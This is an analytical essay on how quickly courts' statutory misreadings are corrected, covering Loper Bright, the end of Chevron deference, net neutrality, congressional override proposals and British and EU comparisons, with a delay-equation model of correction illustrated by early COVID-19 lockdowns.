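Agencies kept some protection. If Congress has given an agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term or to do what is "appropriate", the court only checks that the agency has stayed within its limits. Judges may also consider an agency's view if they find it persuasive, which lawyers call *Skidmore* respect after a 1944 case. Roberts wrote that earlier decisions upholding specific agency actions under *Chevron* remain protected by statutory stare decisis.

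Justice Elena Kagan warned in dissent of a "jolt to the legal system". Three days later, in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors*, the Court gave companies six years from the day a rule first harms them to challenge it, however old the rule is, so even decades-old rules that no court has reviewed can be challenged.

Congress could have abolished *Chevron* deference by statute, though a 2016 bill to do so failed to become law. In *Kimble*, nine years before it overruled *Chevron*, the Court had declined to overrule the same sort of precedent on the grounds that critics could take their objections to Congress.

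### What deference did for agencies

*Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017) examined 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed from 2003 to 2013. Agencies won 77.4 per cent of the time when the court applied *Chevron* and 53.6 per cent when it did not. When judges decided the question for themselves, agencies won 38.5 per cent of the time.

Nearly all of the agencies' advantage came from the second step, in which a court that has found the statute unclear asks whether the agency's reading is reasonable. Agencies won 93.8 per cent of the cases that reached this step, but only 39 per cent of those in which the court found the statute clear.

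These figures probably overstate what deference achieved, because judges chose which test to apply, and a judge who already thought an agency was wrong had a reason to avoid *Chevron*. Eskridge and Lauren Baer found much smaller differences in an earlier study of the Supreme Court, where agencies won 76.2 per cent of cases under *Chevron* and 66 per cent when the justices gave them no deference. *Chevron* seems to have mattered most in the lower courts, which decide nearly all cases.

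### Results since 2024

Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, looked at 91 decisions from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. They work for the Center for Progressive Reform, which generally favors regulation. A win here means the court accepted the agency's reading, even if it struck down the rule for another reason.

| How the court decided | Cases | Agency wins |
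|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling under *Chevron* settled the question | 5 | 5 |
| The statute was clear | 19 | 4 |
| The statute gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 |
| The court chose the best reading of an unclear statute | 49 | 27 |
| Total | 91 | 52 (57%) |

Goodwin and Holm compare their 57 per cent with the 77.4 per cent that agencies won under *Chevron*. A fairer comparison is with the 71 per cent of all interpretations that courts upheld in Barnett and Walker's study, whichever test the courts used. That is a drop of 14 points. The newer figure comes from only 91 cases, so chance alone could move it by about ten points either way. Agencies probably win less often than they did, but it is hard to say how much less.

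The bigger change may be in how often courts find that a statute gives the agency discretion. In the period Barnett and Walker studied, a little over half of all interpretations reached *Chevron*'s second step, where agencies nearly always won. In the newer sample, courts found that Congress had granted discretion in only 18 of 91 cases, about a fifth, though agencies still nearly always won those.

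Justice Department attorneys describe less disruption. In Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*, Lindsay Clayton, who works on tax litigation at the department, calls agencies' win rates "pretty consistent". Lucero (2026), in *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*, reports that a department attorney said appeals courts have mostly upheld agencies' readings. A win rate of 57 per cent would also fit that description. *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright* likewise finds that the ruling has not yet substantially unsettled healthcare law, although opponents have challenged the most controversial rules.

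Some agency readings of statutes survive because judges agree with them. In September 2025 a federal appeals court reconsidered an energy regulator's reading of a statute that it had earlier upheld as reasonable. This time the court upheld it as the best reading, according to the newsletter Recasting Regulations (2025).

Win rates also exclude interpretations that agencies have become too cautious to adopt. If agencies respond to *Loper Bright* by proposing only safe interpretations, they could win as often as before while correcting much less. The same problem arises when judges anticipate overrides and rule so as to avoid them.

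### Net neutrality

The FCC's rules on internet providers are the best-known example of an agency repeatedly reversing itself, though people disagree about which reversals corrected mistakes and which made them. The rules concern net neutrality, the principle that providers should not block lawful content or discriminate against it. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the FCC could impose net neutrality only if broadband counted as a telecommunications service. The president's party normally holds a majority of the commission's five seats.

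| FCC decision | Broadband is | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 (cable only) | An information service | Supreme Court upheld it in 2005 (*Brand X*) |
| February 2015 | A telecommunications service | D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2016 |
| December 2017 | An information service | D.C. Circuit upheld this classification in 2019 |
| April 2024 | A telecommunications service | Sixth Circuit struck it down on 2 January 2025 |

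Under *Chevron*, the D.C. Circuit could uphold opposite readings of the same words three years apart, because it only had to decide whether each was reasonable. But *Loper Bright* came out two months after the FCC adopted its 2024 order, and another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, suspended the order on 1 August 2024, according to Law360's *In re*.

The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) describes how the Sixth Circuit then settled the question. The statute defines an information service as one that offers "a capability" for obtaining or using information. The judges thought broadband plainly did this, since it connects people to websites. *Brand X* had reached the same classification, but the judges did not feel bound by it because it had upheld a different order. They wrote that *Loper Bright* meant "we can end the FCC's vacillations."

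The full court refused to rehear the case in March 2025. On 8 August the groups defending the order announced that they would not seek Supreme Court review, according to Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025). Andrew Jay Schwartzman of the Benton Institute, one of the groups, said in a release quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won’t Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025) that the ruling conflicts with those of two other appeals courts and that the groups expect to raise the issue in a future case.

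Whether the FCC corrected errors well depends on which reading of the statute is right. If broadband is an information service, the commission's mistake was in force for three years, from June 2015 to June 2018, and the commission then fixed it without Congress. If broadband is a telecommunications service, the FCC has been wrong for most of the time since 2002, and the Sixth Circuit has made the mistake much harder to undo. A future commission can't reverse it alone. The Supreme Court would have to take a case, or Congress would have to amend the statute. Members of Congress introduced bills on both sides between 2019 and 2022, but none became law.

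The labor statute from the earlier model shows why such swings happen. The House wants 4 and the president wants 7. Suppose courts would accept any reading from 3 to 8. The president's agency picks 7, and the president vetoes any bill to lower it. If the next president wants 3, the agency moves to 3, and that president vetoes any bill to raise it. The law has moved four points without a new statute, even though the House wanted 4 the whole time. An agency can move quickly because it needs few people's agreement, which also makes its decisions easy for the next administration to undo.

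### How often agencies reverse themselves

In *Loper Bright*, Roberts wrote that *Chevron* let an agency change positions "as much as it likes", leaving people in a "fog of uncertainty". Justice Neil Gorsuch called the result "whiplash". Bressman and Stack (2025), in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, tested this claim. They found 96 decisions from 2004 to 2024 in which the D.C. Circuit upheld an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and checked whether the agency later reversed that reading.

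Agencies had done so in only three cases. One concerned net neutrality. In another, the Labor Department changed its position on which union bodies must file financial reports. In the third, the Education Department dropped and later restored a test of whether colleges prepare students for "gainful employment".

Three out of 96 makes constant reversal look unlikely, but the study has limits. Bressman and Stack count only a switch to a wholly inconsistent legal reading. The government has repeatedly added gray wolves to the endangered species list and removed them, but this does not count because its reading of the statute stayed the same. Agencies also had little time to reverse rules from the last few years. The study leaves out rules that no court reviewed and those reviewed elsewhere.

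Most changes that agencies do make are small. Bressman and Stack cite an earlier study of 183 rules, which agencies had revised 462 times over several decades. Two-thirds of the revisions used procedures meant for minor corrections and uncontroversial changes. This routine maintenance is probably agencies' most valuable contribution to error correction. Congress would never find time to pass hundreds of technical amendments, but an agency can fix a wrong date without anyone having to lobby a committee chair.

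Agencies can also create problems while fixing others. Gorsuch's example was a rule on disability benefits, which veterans cannot collect while on active duty. The Department of Veterans Affairs used to restart the payments automatically when a veteran came home from another tour. It changed the rule so that veterans had to ask, and some who didn't know this lost money. Unlike large companies, most veterans don't employ lawyers to follow such changes. The Cato Institute adds that agencies analyze a rule less carefully when they hurry, so an agency may spend some of the time it saves fixing its own mistakes.

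### Did power shift to agencies?

Christiansen and Eskridge predicted in 2014 that if Congress kept passing few overrides, presidents and agencies would fill the gap. They expected more "administrative overrides", in which an agency works around an outdated Supreme Court decision or displaces it altogether.

Nobody seems to have counted administrative overrides the way congressional ones have been counted, so the evidence is indirect. Presidents used agencies to act on subjects where Congress was stuck, such as power plant emissions and the status of immigrants who arrived as children, but those policies mostly filled gaps that Congress had left rather than correcting courts. Studies that Bressman and Stack cite also found that the total volume of rulemaking has stayed fairly steady for several decades.

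Christiansen and Eskridge were right that Congress would not recover quickly, but their prediction did not anticipate that power would shift from the agencies to the courts, as it did after *Loper Bright*. When an appeals court misreads an unclear statute today, the agency usually can't replace the reading, and Congress is much less likely to do so than it was in the 1990s. That leaves the Supreme Court, which hears only a small fraction of the cases brought to it. The law firm Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* predicts that appeals courts will now disagree with one another more often, since each must find the best reading for itself. Those disagreements would at least bring more misreadings to the Supreme Court's attention.

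Congress could reverse much of this with an ordinary statute. *Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act rather than the Constitution, so a law restoring deference would itself be an override.

### Will Congress write clearer laws?

Supporters of *Loper Bright* hope that it will make Congress legislate more. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) argues that the decision forces legislators to take responsibility for lawmaking they had left to unelected officials. The decision does create an incentive to legislate. Under *Chevron*, a group that disliked the FCC's reading of a statute could wait for the next president, but now both the group and the agency have to persuade Congress.

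Opponents doubt that legislators can or should settle so much detail. In *Senators Markey and Wyden Blast Sixth Circuit Ruling*, published by Markey's office, the two Democrats accuse the judges of basic errors about communications technology and argue that expert regulators are better placed to make complex policy choices. Congress also has reasons unrelated to deference for writing vaguely. In 1991 it left "business necessity" undefined because a definition would have lost votes, and it knew that courts, not an agency, would ultimately decide what the term meant.

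Neither side offers data on how Congress has drafted laws since 2024, and two years is a short time to see a change. The record of overrides partly supports both. Congress is more likely to override a ruling that rejects an agency's view, partly because agencies lobby for overrides, so more agency defeats should produce more of them. But even when Congress was overriding far more statutory rulings than it does now, it left around nine in ten alone, which suggests that a stronger incentive won't be enough.

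Legislators may find it easier to change who decides than to decide more themselves. Before *Loper Bright*, Christiansen and Eskridge advised Congress to choose deliberately whether agencies or courts should interpret a statute. They suggested choosing an agency if the law needs to keep up with current politics and practical needs, and courts if legislators fear that a president or an interest group will capture the agency. After *Loper Bright*, Congress has to make that choice in the text, with phrases such as "as the Secretary considers appropriate". A statute full of such phrases would make clear who fills the gaps, but people would still not know what the law requires of them until the agency decided.

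## Legislatures that correct courts faster

In 2010 the British Parliament took two weeks to reverse the effect of a Supreme Court ruling, while the European Union once needed more than ten years to override a court ruling. Much of the difference comes from how many people have to agree before the law can change.

| Ruling | Correcting law | Time from ruling to enactment |
|---|---|---|
| *Ahmed v Treasury* (UK, 27 January 2010) | Temporary asset-freezing act, 10 February 2010 | 14 days |
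| *Reilly* (UK, 12 February 2013) | Jobseekers (Back to Work Schemes) Act, 26 March 2013 | 42 days |
| *Barker v Corus* (UK, 3 May 2006) | Compensation Act, 25 July 2006 | 83 days |
| *Laval* (EU, 18 December 2007) | Revised rules on posted workers, 28 June 2018 | 10½ years |

The median American override takes a little over four and a half years. The cases in the table are extreme, though, and don't show how long a typical British or European correction takes.

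### Weeks in Britain

British ministers can usually reverse a court ruling through legislation, because the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of its timetable. The House of Lords can delay a bill but seldom stops one, and there is no presidential veto.

*Barker* concerned mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Many victims worked for several negligent employers and cannot prove which one's asbestos made them ill. From 2002 a victim could sue any one of these employers, and in practice that employer paid the full damages. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held in *Barker* that each employer owed only a share, based on how much it had added to the risk. Suppose a claim is worth £150,000 and three employers contributed equally to the risk, but two have gone bankrupt. Under this rule the victim would get £50,000. According to the official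 notes in the Department for Constitutional Affairs' *Compensation Act 2006* (2006), nobody had asked the judges to consider the practical effects of their decision.

Victims' groups and trade unions campaigned against the ruling, and the government added a correction to a bill already before Parliament. Kazan-Allen (2006), in *Historic Victory over Barker!*, described this as the first time in living memory that a government had reversed the Law Lords within weeks. According to *Award for asbestosis* (2006), a newsletter from the law firm Thompsons, the amendment had cross-party support, although the opposition in the Lords had some concerns about making it retroactive.

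Parliament acted so quickly that there was little damage to undo. Courts had put most mesothelioma cases on hold. The *Compensation Act 2006* covered every case still open on the day of the ruling, and people whose cases had ended since then could ask a court to change the result. Congress could not have reopened final judgments in this way.

*Barker* interpreted judge-made law, so the act was not an override in the strict sense. The act also covers only mesothelioma, and in 2016 the Court of Appeal used *Barker*'s method to divide the damages in a lung cancer case.

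The Treasury had used orders made under the United Nations Act 1946 to freeze the assets of terrorism suspects. In *Ahmed*, the Supreme Court held that the act did not authorize this, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2010). The Treasury asked the Court to suspend its ruling while Parliament legislated, but the Court refused. Its president, Lord Phillips, objected to a procedure "designed to obfuscate the effect of its judgment", UKSC Blog's follow-up *New Judgment* (2010) reports. Six days later, the UK Parliament's *Terrorist Asset-Freezing (Temporary Provisions) Act 2010* (2010) restored the Treasury's powers.

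According to *Terrorist Asset-Freezing Bill*, a page from the law reform charity JUSTICE, the quick act was a stopgap that expired at the end of the year, and Parliament replaced it with a permanent act in December. The permanent act required the Treasury to reasonably believe that someone was involved in terrorism before freezing their assets for more than 30 days, a stricter test than the reasonable suspicion that had been enough under the old orders.

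### A decade in the EU

Laval, a Latvian company, sent workers to renovate a school in Sweden and refused to sign a Swedish collective agreement on pay. A Swedish union blockaded the site. The EU's Court of Justice held that the blockade unlawfully restricted Laval's freedom to provide services. It also read a 1996 directive on posted workers (those their employer sends temporarily to another EU country) as limiting what the host country could demand. On pay, the host country could require only minimum rates.

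Trade unions in richer countries wanted to reverse this, but many governments in central and eastern Europe did not, because lower wages helped their companies compete. In 2012 the European Commission proposed a law on the right to strike, then withdrew it after national parliaments objected. In 2016 it proposed new rules on posted workers. Parliaments in eleven countries objected to those too, but this time the Commission persisted, and the directive passed in 2018. It entitled posted workers to pay under the host country's normal rules, not just its minimum rates.

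Governments had until July 2020 to apply the new rules, so the full delay from ruling to correction was more than twelve and a half years. Even then, the directive corrected only part of the ruling, because the Court's decision about the blockade rested partly on an EU treaty, which a directive cannot change.

### What speed costs

The table's remaining British case shows what can go wrong when correction is easy. Cait Reilly, an unemployed graduate, had to work unpaid in a discount shop or risk losing her benefits. The Court of Appeal held that the regulations behind several such schemes were invalid because they did not describe the schemes as the Jobseekers Act 1995 required. The government said it might have to repay up to £130 million to people whose benefits it had stopped.

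Parliament instead made the regulations valid retroactively. The bill passed all its Commons stages in one day. An earlier government had used the War Damage Act in much the same way.

The litigation over the act lasted much longer than Parliament's debate on it. In 2014 the High Court declared that the act violated the right to a fair hearing, and in 2016 the Court of Appeal agreed, but only for people who had already begun legal challenges. Such a declaration leaves an act in force, and the government did not change the law for those people until 2020. Parliament could have fixed its mistake as fast as it had made it, but ministers were in no hurry, and hardly anyone else could force a vote.

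With fewer veto players, a government corrects courts' mistakes faster but also introduces mistakes faster. In the model of the labor statute, the House wants 4 and the president wants 7, so any ruling from 4 to 7 is safe from override. If one government controls the whole process and wants 4, only a ruling of 4 is safe. If a court misreads a compromise at 4.5 as 6, that government will quickly override it, though it will move the law to 4, not back to 4.5. It will override a ruling of 6 just as quickly when 6 is the correct reading.

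If the Court misread the directive in *Laval*, the slow procedure for correcting it meant that posted workers lost wages for more than a decade. But if the Court read the directive correctly, the same procedure protected a bargain that the poorer countries had relied on.

### The Supreme Court Review Act

American reformers have mostly tried to remove particular obstacles, especially the filibuster, and leave the rest of the process alone. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat from Rhode Island, introduced the best-known proposal in July 2022. The U.S. Senate's *Supreme Court Review Act of 2022* (2022) would apply whenever the Supreme Court interprets a provision of a federal statute for the first time or reinterprets one. It would also cover constitutional rulings that reduce an individual right, to which Congress could respond with new statutory protections. The Senate procedure would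 work like this:

1. Within two days of the ruling, the head of the Government Accountability Office notifies Congress.
2. Within ten days of session, a senator can move to send the notice to a committee with instructions to report a bill. If 16 senators sign the motion, debate on it lasts at most four hours.
3. If the motion passes, the committee has 30 days to report. Forty senators can also put their own version on the calendar, even if the committee misses its deadline.
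4. Within ten days after that, senators can call up either version. Debate lasts at most ten hours, with no amendments, and a vote follows immediately.

The process would take about two months if the Senate stayed in session. But the Court issues many of its most important rulings in late June, and Congress usually recesses in August. The last ten days of the process are calendar days, so if a committee reported the bill during the recess, the time for calling it up could run out before the senators came back.

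The Niskanen Center's *Checking the Court* praises the bill for bringing measures directly to the floor of both chambers. But in the House, the bill only requires committees to report measures and sets no deadline for a final vote. The president could still veto any measure that passed.

The notice would help with detection, since Congress would hear about every new reading of a statute, no matter which side had lost. The title of each bill would also have to name the decision, which should make the override harder for lawyers and citation services to miss. But the bill could amend only the provision the Court had interpreted and others "directly implicated" by it. That might make it hard to fix similar wording in other laws, and the Court has treated the failure to fix such wording as deliberate.

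The fast track would probably help most when the president and majorities in both chambers already agree. It would have gotten the Ledbetter bill past the filibuster in 2008, but President Bush had threatened to veto the bill.

### The worry about the filibuster

Bruhl (2023) argues in *The Supreme Court Review Act* that the proposal would promote dialogue between Congress and the Court by making it easier to respond to controversial cases. The worry, which he names in his subtitle, is that it would destabilize the filibuster.

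The Court interprets dozens of statutes a year, on subjects from immigration to bankruptcy, and each ruling would give the Senate majority a chance to pass a law without 60 votes. The drafters tried to limit this by letting any senator object to material unrelated to the ruling, which would then need 60 votes to stay in the bill.

*Supreme Court Review Act*, from Senator Whitehouse's office, names the Congressional Review Act as the bill's model, and recent use of that law suggests that such limits are fragile. The law lets Congress reject new agency rules by a simple majority. *From Destruction to Construction*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, reports that Congress used it 22 times in the first year of President Trump's second term. Three of those resolutions canceled permissions for California to set its own vehicle emissions standards. The Government Accountability Office and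 the Senate's parliamentarian had both concluded that the law did not cover such permissions, but the majority voted for the resolutions anyway. A majority that wanted to add an unrelated provision to a Supreme Court correction could presumably ignore the limits too.

Supporters of the Review Act may not mind, since many of them would like to end the filibuster. But a party should expect its opponents to use the fast track too.

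### Narrower fast tracks

Senator Ron Wyden's 2024 bill, the *Restoring Congressional Authority Act*, would mainly restore *Chevron* deference. It also contains a fast track for cases in which a federal appeals court rejects an agency's reading of a statute as unreasonable. Members would have 60 days, not counting long recesses, to introduce a resolution overturning the decision. If a Senate committee did not act on the resolution within 20 days, 30 senators could force it out of committee, and debate would be limited to ten hours.

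This would reach appeals court rulings, which Congress seldom corrects. However, the fast track would apply only when a court rejects an agency's reading, so it wouldn't help people who lose because a court wrongly upheld one.

*A Congressional Review Act for the Major Questions Doctrine* (Walker, 2022) proposes an even narrower process, limited to rulings under the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. When a court blocks a rule for lack of that authorization, Congress would get a quick vote on whether to grant it. Walker considers this more politically realistic than a process covering every statutory ruling.

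Christiansen and Eskridge would let the justices start the process. If six of them certified an issue to Congress and a committee then reported a bill, the committee's chamber would have to vote on it promptly, without a filibuster. The committees could also take no action. This would give some force to the invitations that justices already write, but it would not have helped Lilly Ledbetter, because only four justices dissented in her case. Christiansen and Eskridge chose six to keep out merely partisan matters. That made sense in 2014, when neither party's appointees held six seats, but Republican appointees have held six since 2020 and could certify an issue on their own.

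Congress has adopted none of these ideas. Whitehouse reintroduced his bill in September 2024 as the U.S. Senate's *Supreme Court Review Act of 2024* (2024), with nine Democratic cosponsors. The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee, and both it and Wyden's bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In July 2026 Whitehouse and three colleagues reintroduced a different reform, 18-year terms for justices, according to his office's *Whitehouse, Booker, Blumenthal, Padilla Reintroduce Supreme Court Term Limits Bill* (2026).

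### Laws that expire

All these proposals depend on someone in Congress objecting to a ruling. A statute with an expiry date comes back to Congress whether or not anyone has complained. Walker (2024), in *Congress and the Shifting Sands*, recommends using such dates more often, partly so that Congress would regularly review court decisions that limit agencies. Congress already sets expiry dates in the laws covering farm programs, the Federal Aviation Administration and the fees that drug companies pay to the Food and Drug Administration.

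If Congress renewed a statute every five years and courts misread it at random times, a misreading would wait two and a half years for review on average, and never more than five. That average is about the same as the median wait for overrides meant to correct a mistake, but scheduled renewal would also cover rulings that hurt people with no lobbyists.

The Voting Rights Act shows that this can work. Some of its provisions were due to expire in 2007. When Congress renewed them in 2006, it also overrode Supreme Court rulings from 2000 and 2003 that had narrowed them.

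The consequences of expiry have to be bad enough to make Congress act, but not so bad that a missed deadline causes a disaster. Walker calls it "bold yet foolish" to put an expiry date on every federal program. For the Clean Air Act, he suggests that expiry might stop the Environmental Protection Agency from issuing new rules and permits while leaving existing ones in force. Environmental groups and companies would both dislike that, so they would have a reason to negotiate.

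An expiry date also gives power to people who want the program to end, because they only have to block the renewal. Congress often avoids the review by extending a law for a few months without changing it, as it did repeatedly with the farm and aviation laws after they expired in 2023. Courts sometimes presume that when Congress reenacts a statute unchanged, it accepts their interpretation. A hurried renewal can therefore make a misreading harder to remove.

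## When delayed correction can keep up with a growing error

Whether a correction that takes five years comes soon enough depends on how the delay compares with the error's doubling time, the time in which the uncorrected error, or the harm it does, doubles. Simple mathematics shows how long the delay can be before correction stops working. Most legal errors seem to grow slowly enough for Congress to correct them in time, but some errors in public policy don't.

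### Harm before the correction arrives

Let T be the correction delay in years and h the harm that a misreading does each year. If h stays constant, the total harm before correction is h × T, so halving the delay halves the harm. A ruling that wrongly defeats 1,000 workers' claims a year will have defeated 4,640 after 4.64 years, the median delay before an override.

If the harm doubles every d years, the yearly harm after T years is 2^(T/d) times what it was at the start. The total harm over that period is h × (d ÷ 0.693) × (2^(T/d) − 1), where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The table applies this formula to the same 1,000 workers a year and the same delay.

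| Doubling time | Yearly harm at correction, compared with the start | Workers harmed by then |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1 times | 4,640 |
| 5 years | 1.9 times | 6,500 |
| 1 year | 25 times | 34,500 |
| 1 month | 58 quadrillion times | Everyone |

The last row is impossible because an error that doubled every month would reach every worker in the United States in less than two years and could not grow any further. Congress would still be nearly three years from acting.

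Faster correction matters much more when errors grow. If an error doubles every year, halving the delay cuts the number of workers harmed from 34,500 to about 5,800, a drop of more than 80 per cent.

### Why correcting harder can make things worse

A correction also goes out of date as the error grows. If Congress drafts an override to fit the error as it first appeared, and the error doubles before the override passes, the override leaves an error as large as the original. Something like this happened with *Lorance*. Some lower courts had begun applying it to promotions by the time Congress corrected it, but the correction covered only seniority systems.

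A legislature or agency can keep revising the rule, but each revision still responds to old information. Engineers describe this situation with a delay equation:

x′(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − T)

Here x(t) is the size of the error at time t, and x′(t) is how fast it is changing. The growth rate a equals 0.693 ÷ d. The correction strength k is the share of the observed error that corrections remove per year. Because of the delay, corrections respond to x(t − T), the error T years earlier.

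Without a delay, any k larger than a would shrink the error, and a larger k would shrink it faster. With a delay, a strong correction overshoots. For example, a benefits agency might underpay people by $100 a month and, each year, raise payments by the full underpayment shown in its figures, which are two years out of date. After one year the payments are right, but the figures still show a $100 shortfall, so the agency raises payments twice more. By the third year it is overpaying by $200. It then cuts payments for too long, and by the seventh year it is underpaying by $300. If it had corrected only a quarter of the reported error each year, the underpayment would have disappeared within five years, and the agency would never have overpaid by more than about $14.

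The limit on the delay comes from the borderline case, in which the error swings back and forth forever at a constant size. Write this swing as x(t) = cos(ωt), where ω is its speed. Putting it into the equation gives two conditions:

a = k·cos(ωT) and ω = k·sin(ωT)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives tan(ωT) = ω/a, which rearranges to aT = ωT ÷ tan(ωT). As the delay lengthens, the first such swing appears when ωT is between 0 and 90 degrees. An angle in that range, measured in radians, is smaller than its tangent, so aT is below 1 at the borderline. If aT is 1 or more, the delay is too long for any correction strength k to work.

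Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, reach the same limit and give the longest tolerable delay for each correction strength k as arccos(a/k) ÷ √(k² − a²). This delay shrinks toward zero as k grows.

Since a is 0.693 ÷ d, the condition aT < 1 means the doubling time must be longer than about 0.69 times the delay. At the median delay of 4.64 years, that is 3.2 years. Judging by Westlaw's average lag in flagging overrides, some courts might take another four years to notice the amendment. The doubling time would then have to be at least 6 years.

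Even a slower error leaves a limited range of workable corrections. These are the limits on k when the delay is 4.64 years:

| Doubling time | Corrections must remove more than | But less than |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0% a year | 34% a year |
| 10 years | 7% a year | 30% a year |
| 5 years | 14% a year | 26% a year |
| 3.5 years | 20% a year | 22% a year |
| 3 years | Nothing works | Nothing works |

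The first row uses the rule in *Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) that k × T must stay below π/2 for an error that doesn't grow by itself. At 3.5 years, a legislature would have to get the strength of its response almost exactly right.

This model describes repeated adjustments in proportion to the error. It doesn't apply to an override that completely replaces a bad rule, because that removes the error in one step, however large it has become. But Congress often corrects only part of a problem, and it returns to the same provisions. Christiansen and Eskridge found that Congress amended the typical provision affected by an override four times between 1967 and 2011, or about once every eleven years.

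### Can a smarter correction do better?

A corrector who knows about the delay can aim at where the error will be instead of where it was. Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist (2018), in *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation*, report a limit for the broad class of correction rules that are linear and don't change over time. If one such rule has to work for every delay from zero up to some maximum, that maximum cannot exceed 2/a. This is twice the limit for simple proportional correction. At the median delay, it would lower the shortest doubling time that correction can keep up with from 3.2 years to 1.6.

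A corrector that knows the delay and the growth rate exactly can in theory use prediction to overcome an even longer delay. Kunisch and Rodrigues design a correction of this kind. But any mistake in the starting estimate grows in the forecast by the same factor as the error itself, 2^(T/d). If the error doubles every year and the delay is the median one, a legislature that misjudges today's error by 4 per cent will misjudge its future size by about the size of today's error.

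People rarely know how strongly a correction will work either. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?*, applies a stricter engineering standard that leaves a safety margin for this uncertainty and requires the delay to be less than 0.225 doubling times. At the median override delay, an error meets this standard only if it doubles no more than once every 21 years. Correction may still work when the standard isn't met, because the standard is for reliable control. But a legislature that only just meets the 3.2-year limit has almost no room for mistakes.

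### The point of no return

Some errors do permanent damage once they reach a certain size. If an error starts at size x₀, doubles every d years, and becomes irreversible at size L, the correction has to arrive in less than d × log₂(L ÷ x₀) years. An error that starts at one-eighth of L reaches it after three doublings. If it doubles every year, the median override would come more than a year and a half too late.

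An error can also grow too large to correct. In *Respect the Unstable*, an article about dangerous machines, the engineer Gunter Stein (2003) explains that no controller with limited force can stabilize an unstable system from every starting point. If an error grows at a rate of a per year and corrections can reduce it by at most U per year, any error larger than U/a will keep growing even under the maximum correction.

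Suppose a misreading denies people $100 million a year in benefits, and this error grows at a rate of 0.2 (doubling about every three and a half years). The error is growing by $20 million a year, so if Congress can reduce it by only $15 million a year, Congress falls further behind every year. If the error were $50 million, it would grow by only $10 million a year, and Congress could shrink it. The dividing line is $75 million, where the error grows as fast as Congress can reduce it. But the error grows about two and a half times during a delay of 4.64 years, so it has to start below about $30 million for Congress to catch up.

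A correction can be limited in how quickly it changes as well as in how large it is. Stein's example is the Saab Gripen, an unstable fighter aircraft that crashed while landing on an early test flight in 1989. According to the reports he cites, the control hardware worked, but the control software became unstable when the aircraft's control surfaces could not move fast enough.

### Errors that arrive too fast to handle

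A legislature also needs time to deal with each error. If λ errors arrive per year and the legislature can correct at most μ per year, the backlog grows by λ − μ each year when λ is greater than μ. This can happen even if no single error grows.

Suppose the Supreme Court produces five readings a year that Congress would want to change. In the 1990s Congress passed about ten overrides a year, which would have been more than enough to keep up. In the 2000s it passed fewer than three a year, so a backlog of more than 20 would have built up over the decade. These rates are only a rough guide to capacity, because they include updating overrides and Congress may have been able to pass more than it did.

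Delays can become long well before the legislature reaches full capacity. In the simplest model of a queue, where errors arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to fix, the average time from arrival to correction is 1 ÷ (μ − λ) years, where μ is the number of errors the legislature can handle per year and λ is the average number that arrive. If it can handle ten a year, correcting an error takes about ten weeks on average when five arrive, a year when nine arrive, and ten years when 9.9 arrive. Time spent in the queue adds to the correction delay, so a busy legislature may fail to keep up with a growing error that it could have controlled in a quieter year.

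Congress has many things to do besides overriding court rulings. Christiansen and Eskridge classified the laws passed in 2005–06 and found that 73 per cent dealt with six subjects that produce very few overrides, including federal spending, land use and international trade. Congress can save time by correcting several rulings in one act, as it did in 1991, but a large act takes longer to negotiate.

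### Why legal errors are usually slow enough

There are no good measurements of how fast legal misreadings spread, but the way courts work suggests that most spread slowly. Someone has to have a dispute, find a lawyer and sue before a court can misread a statute at all. A trial judge's mistake doesn't bind other judges. A federal appeals court's mistake generally binds only the courts in its region, and other appeals courts can disagree. (Copies of an AI model, by contrast, can all act on the same mistake at once.)

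When the Supreme Court misreads a statute, the error spreads across the country immediately in one large jump, and the harm usually becomes fairly steady afterwards. *Ledbetter* could harm only workers who had missed the deadline for challenging a pay decision, and there was no reason for their number to double every year. When the growth rate a is close to zero, aT is small even if Congress takes ten years to act.

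Some misreadings grow after the ruling, as those in *Sutton* and *Toyota* did when lower courts extended them to more illnesses. However, this growth depends on new lawsuits, and it slows once most of the people affected are already losing their cases. It seems plausible that such an error takes five years or more to double, although that is a guess.

Most legal errors probably grow slowly enough for delayed correction to keep up. But slow growth doesn't make Congress act, and Congress could still lack the capacity to correct many of these errors, especially since 1998. Slow growth also doesn't help people whose losses are permanent.

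### A case where harm outran correction

During the first COVID-19 restrictions in Europe, an error in regulation grew faster than officials could correct it. Casella fitted a simple epidemic model to the outbreaks of early 2020. Governments set restrictions using daily counts of positive tests, but people were usually tested only after they developed serious symptoms, and laboratories then took time to report the results.

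| Country | Doubling time at first | Doubling time just before lockdown took effect | Delay before case reports showed the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2.6 days | 5.2 days | 9 days |
| France | 2.8 days | 5.3 days | 12 days |
| UK | 3.4 days | 5.8 days | 10 days |

Governments also needed two to four days to decide on a measure and put it into effect. According to Casella, the British government followed a policy of mitigation until 16 March, managing the epidemic so that hospitals could cope rather than trying to stop it. If infections double every 3.4 days, they grow almost eightfold in ten days. Even if they double every 5.8 days, the condition aT < 1 requires a delay shorter than 8.4 days, and the reporting delay alone was longer than that. Ministers could not have controlled the epidemic by gradually tightening the rules in response to the latest figures.

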